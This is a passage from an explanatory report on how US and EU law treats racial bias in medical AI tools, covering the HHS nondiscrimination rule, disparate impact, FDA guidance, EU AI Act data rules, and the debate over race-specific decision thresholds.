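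The HHS nondiscrimination rule requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race or another protected trait, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* describes the requirement more broadly, as taking steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using AI. The rule's wording clearly covers a calculator with a race term but probably not an image model that takes in only pixels, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to the model's use. The duty to look for problems is therefore weakest for models whose developers left race out, even though such models can make very unequal errors.

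A court later struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. Section 92.210, the regulation on decision tools, isn't on the list of those parts that the Federal Register (2026) published in June, so it survived the ruling.

Another change, a 2026 HHS rule, may matter more. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that HHS stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programs. Disparate impact is the natural legal argument against a model that never receives race but misses more disease in one racial group. Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so the rule probably makes HHS less likely to act against such a model under either law.

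The FDA decides whether companies may sell medical AI devices. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that developers report how their devices perform in different patient groups, including racial groups. Walston and colleagues point out that FDA authorization, like the European CE mark, indicates that a product works for its intended purpose, not that it is free of bias against particular groups.

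European law restricts the processing of data about racial or ethnic origin, which can make an audit by race difficult. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. They may process such data only if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't be enough. They must limit access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. The exception doesn't authorize the use of race as a routine input.

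US federal requirements are narrowing, so hospitals may have to demand audits themselves. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) includes a checklist for auditing a product before buying it, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as a variable.

### Whether correcting for race is discrimination

The case against race-aware correction is that it openly does what discrimination law is meant to prevent. Two patients with the same score get different decisions because of their recorded race. That record may be wrong, and even when it is right, it describes a group and not the patient. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that in some situations their method amounts to a kind of affirmative action.

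The current US administration takes a strict view of such policies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) says it will no longer "sort people by race", according to *‘Common sense’: HHS restores individual-based civil rights* (Lucas, 2026), an article from a conservative outlet. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions at Duke's medical school. A hospital that set a different threshold for each race would be subject to the same two laws, although the Duke case did not involve software.

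Defenders of correction reply that a shared threshold isn't neutral if the same score reflects different levels of risk in different groups. When a Black patient with a score of 0.9 has more than twice the risk of a White patient with the same score, sending both home gives the Black patient worse care. These defenders argue that using separate thresholds corrects for a faulty measurement, and that refusing to do so treats patients unequally.

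Both arguments are right in some cases. If a model's scores understate risk in one group, separate thresholds give patients with equal risk equal care. The charge of discrimination is then a weak moral objection, though it may still succeed in court. If the scores are accurate and separate thresholds are used to equalize error rates, patients with equal risk get different care because of their race. That needs a separate justification, such as evidence that one group benefits more from early treatment.

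The objection is much weaker against audits, because an audit doesn't change any patient's result. It may also be possible to correct some gaps without using a patient's race. For example, Lotter narrowed the gap between Black and White patients by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, but needed recorded race to detect that effect.
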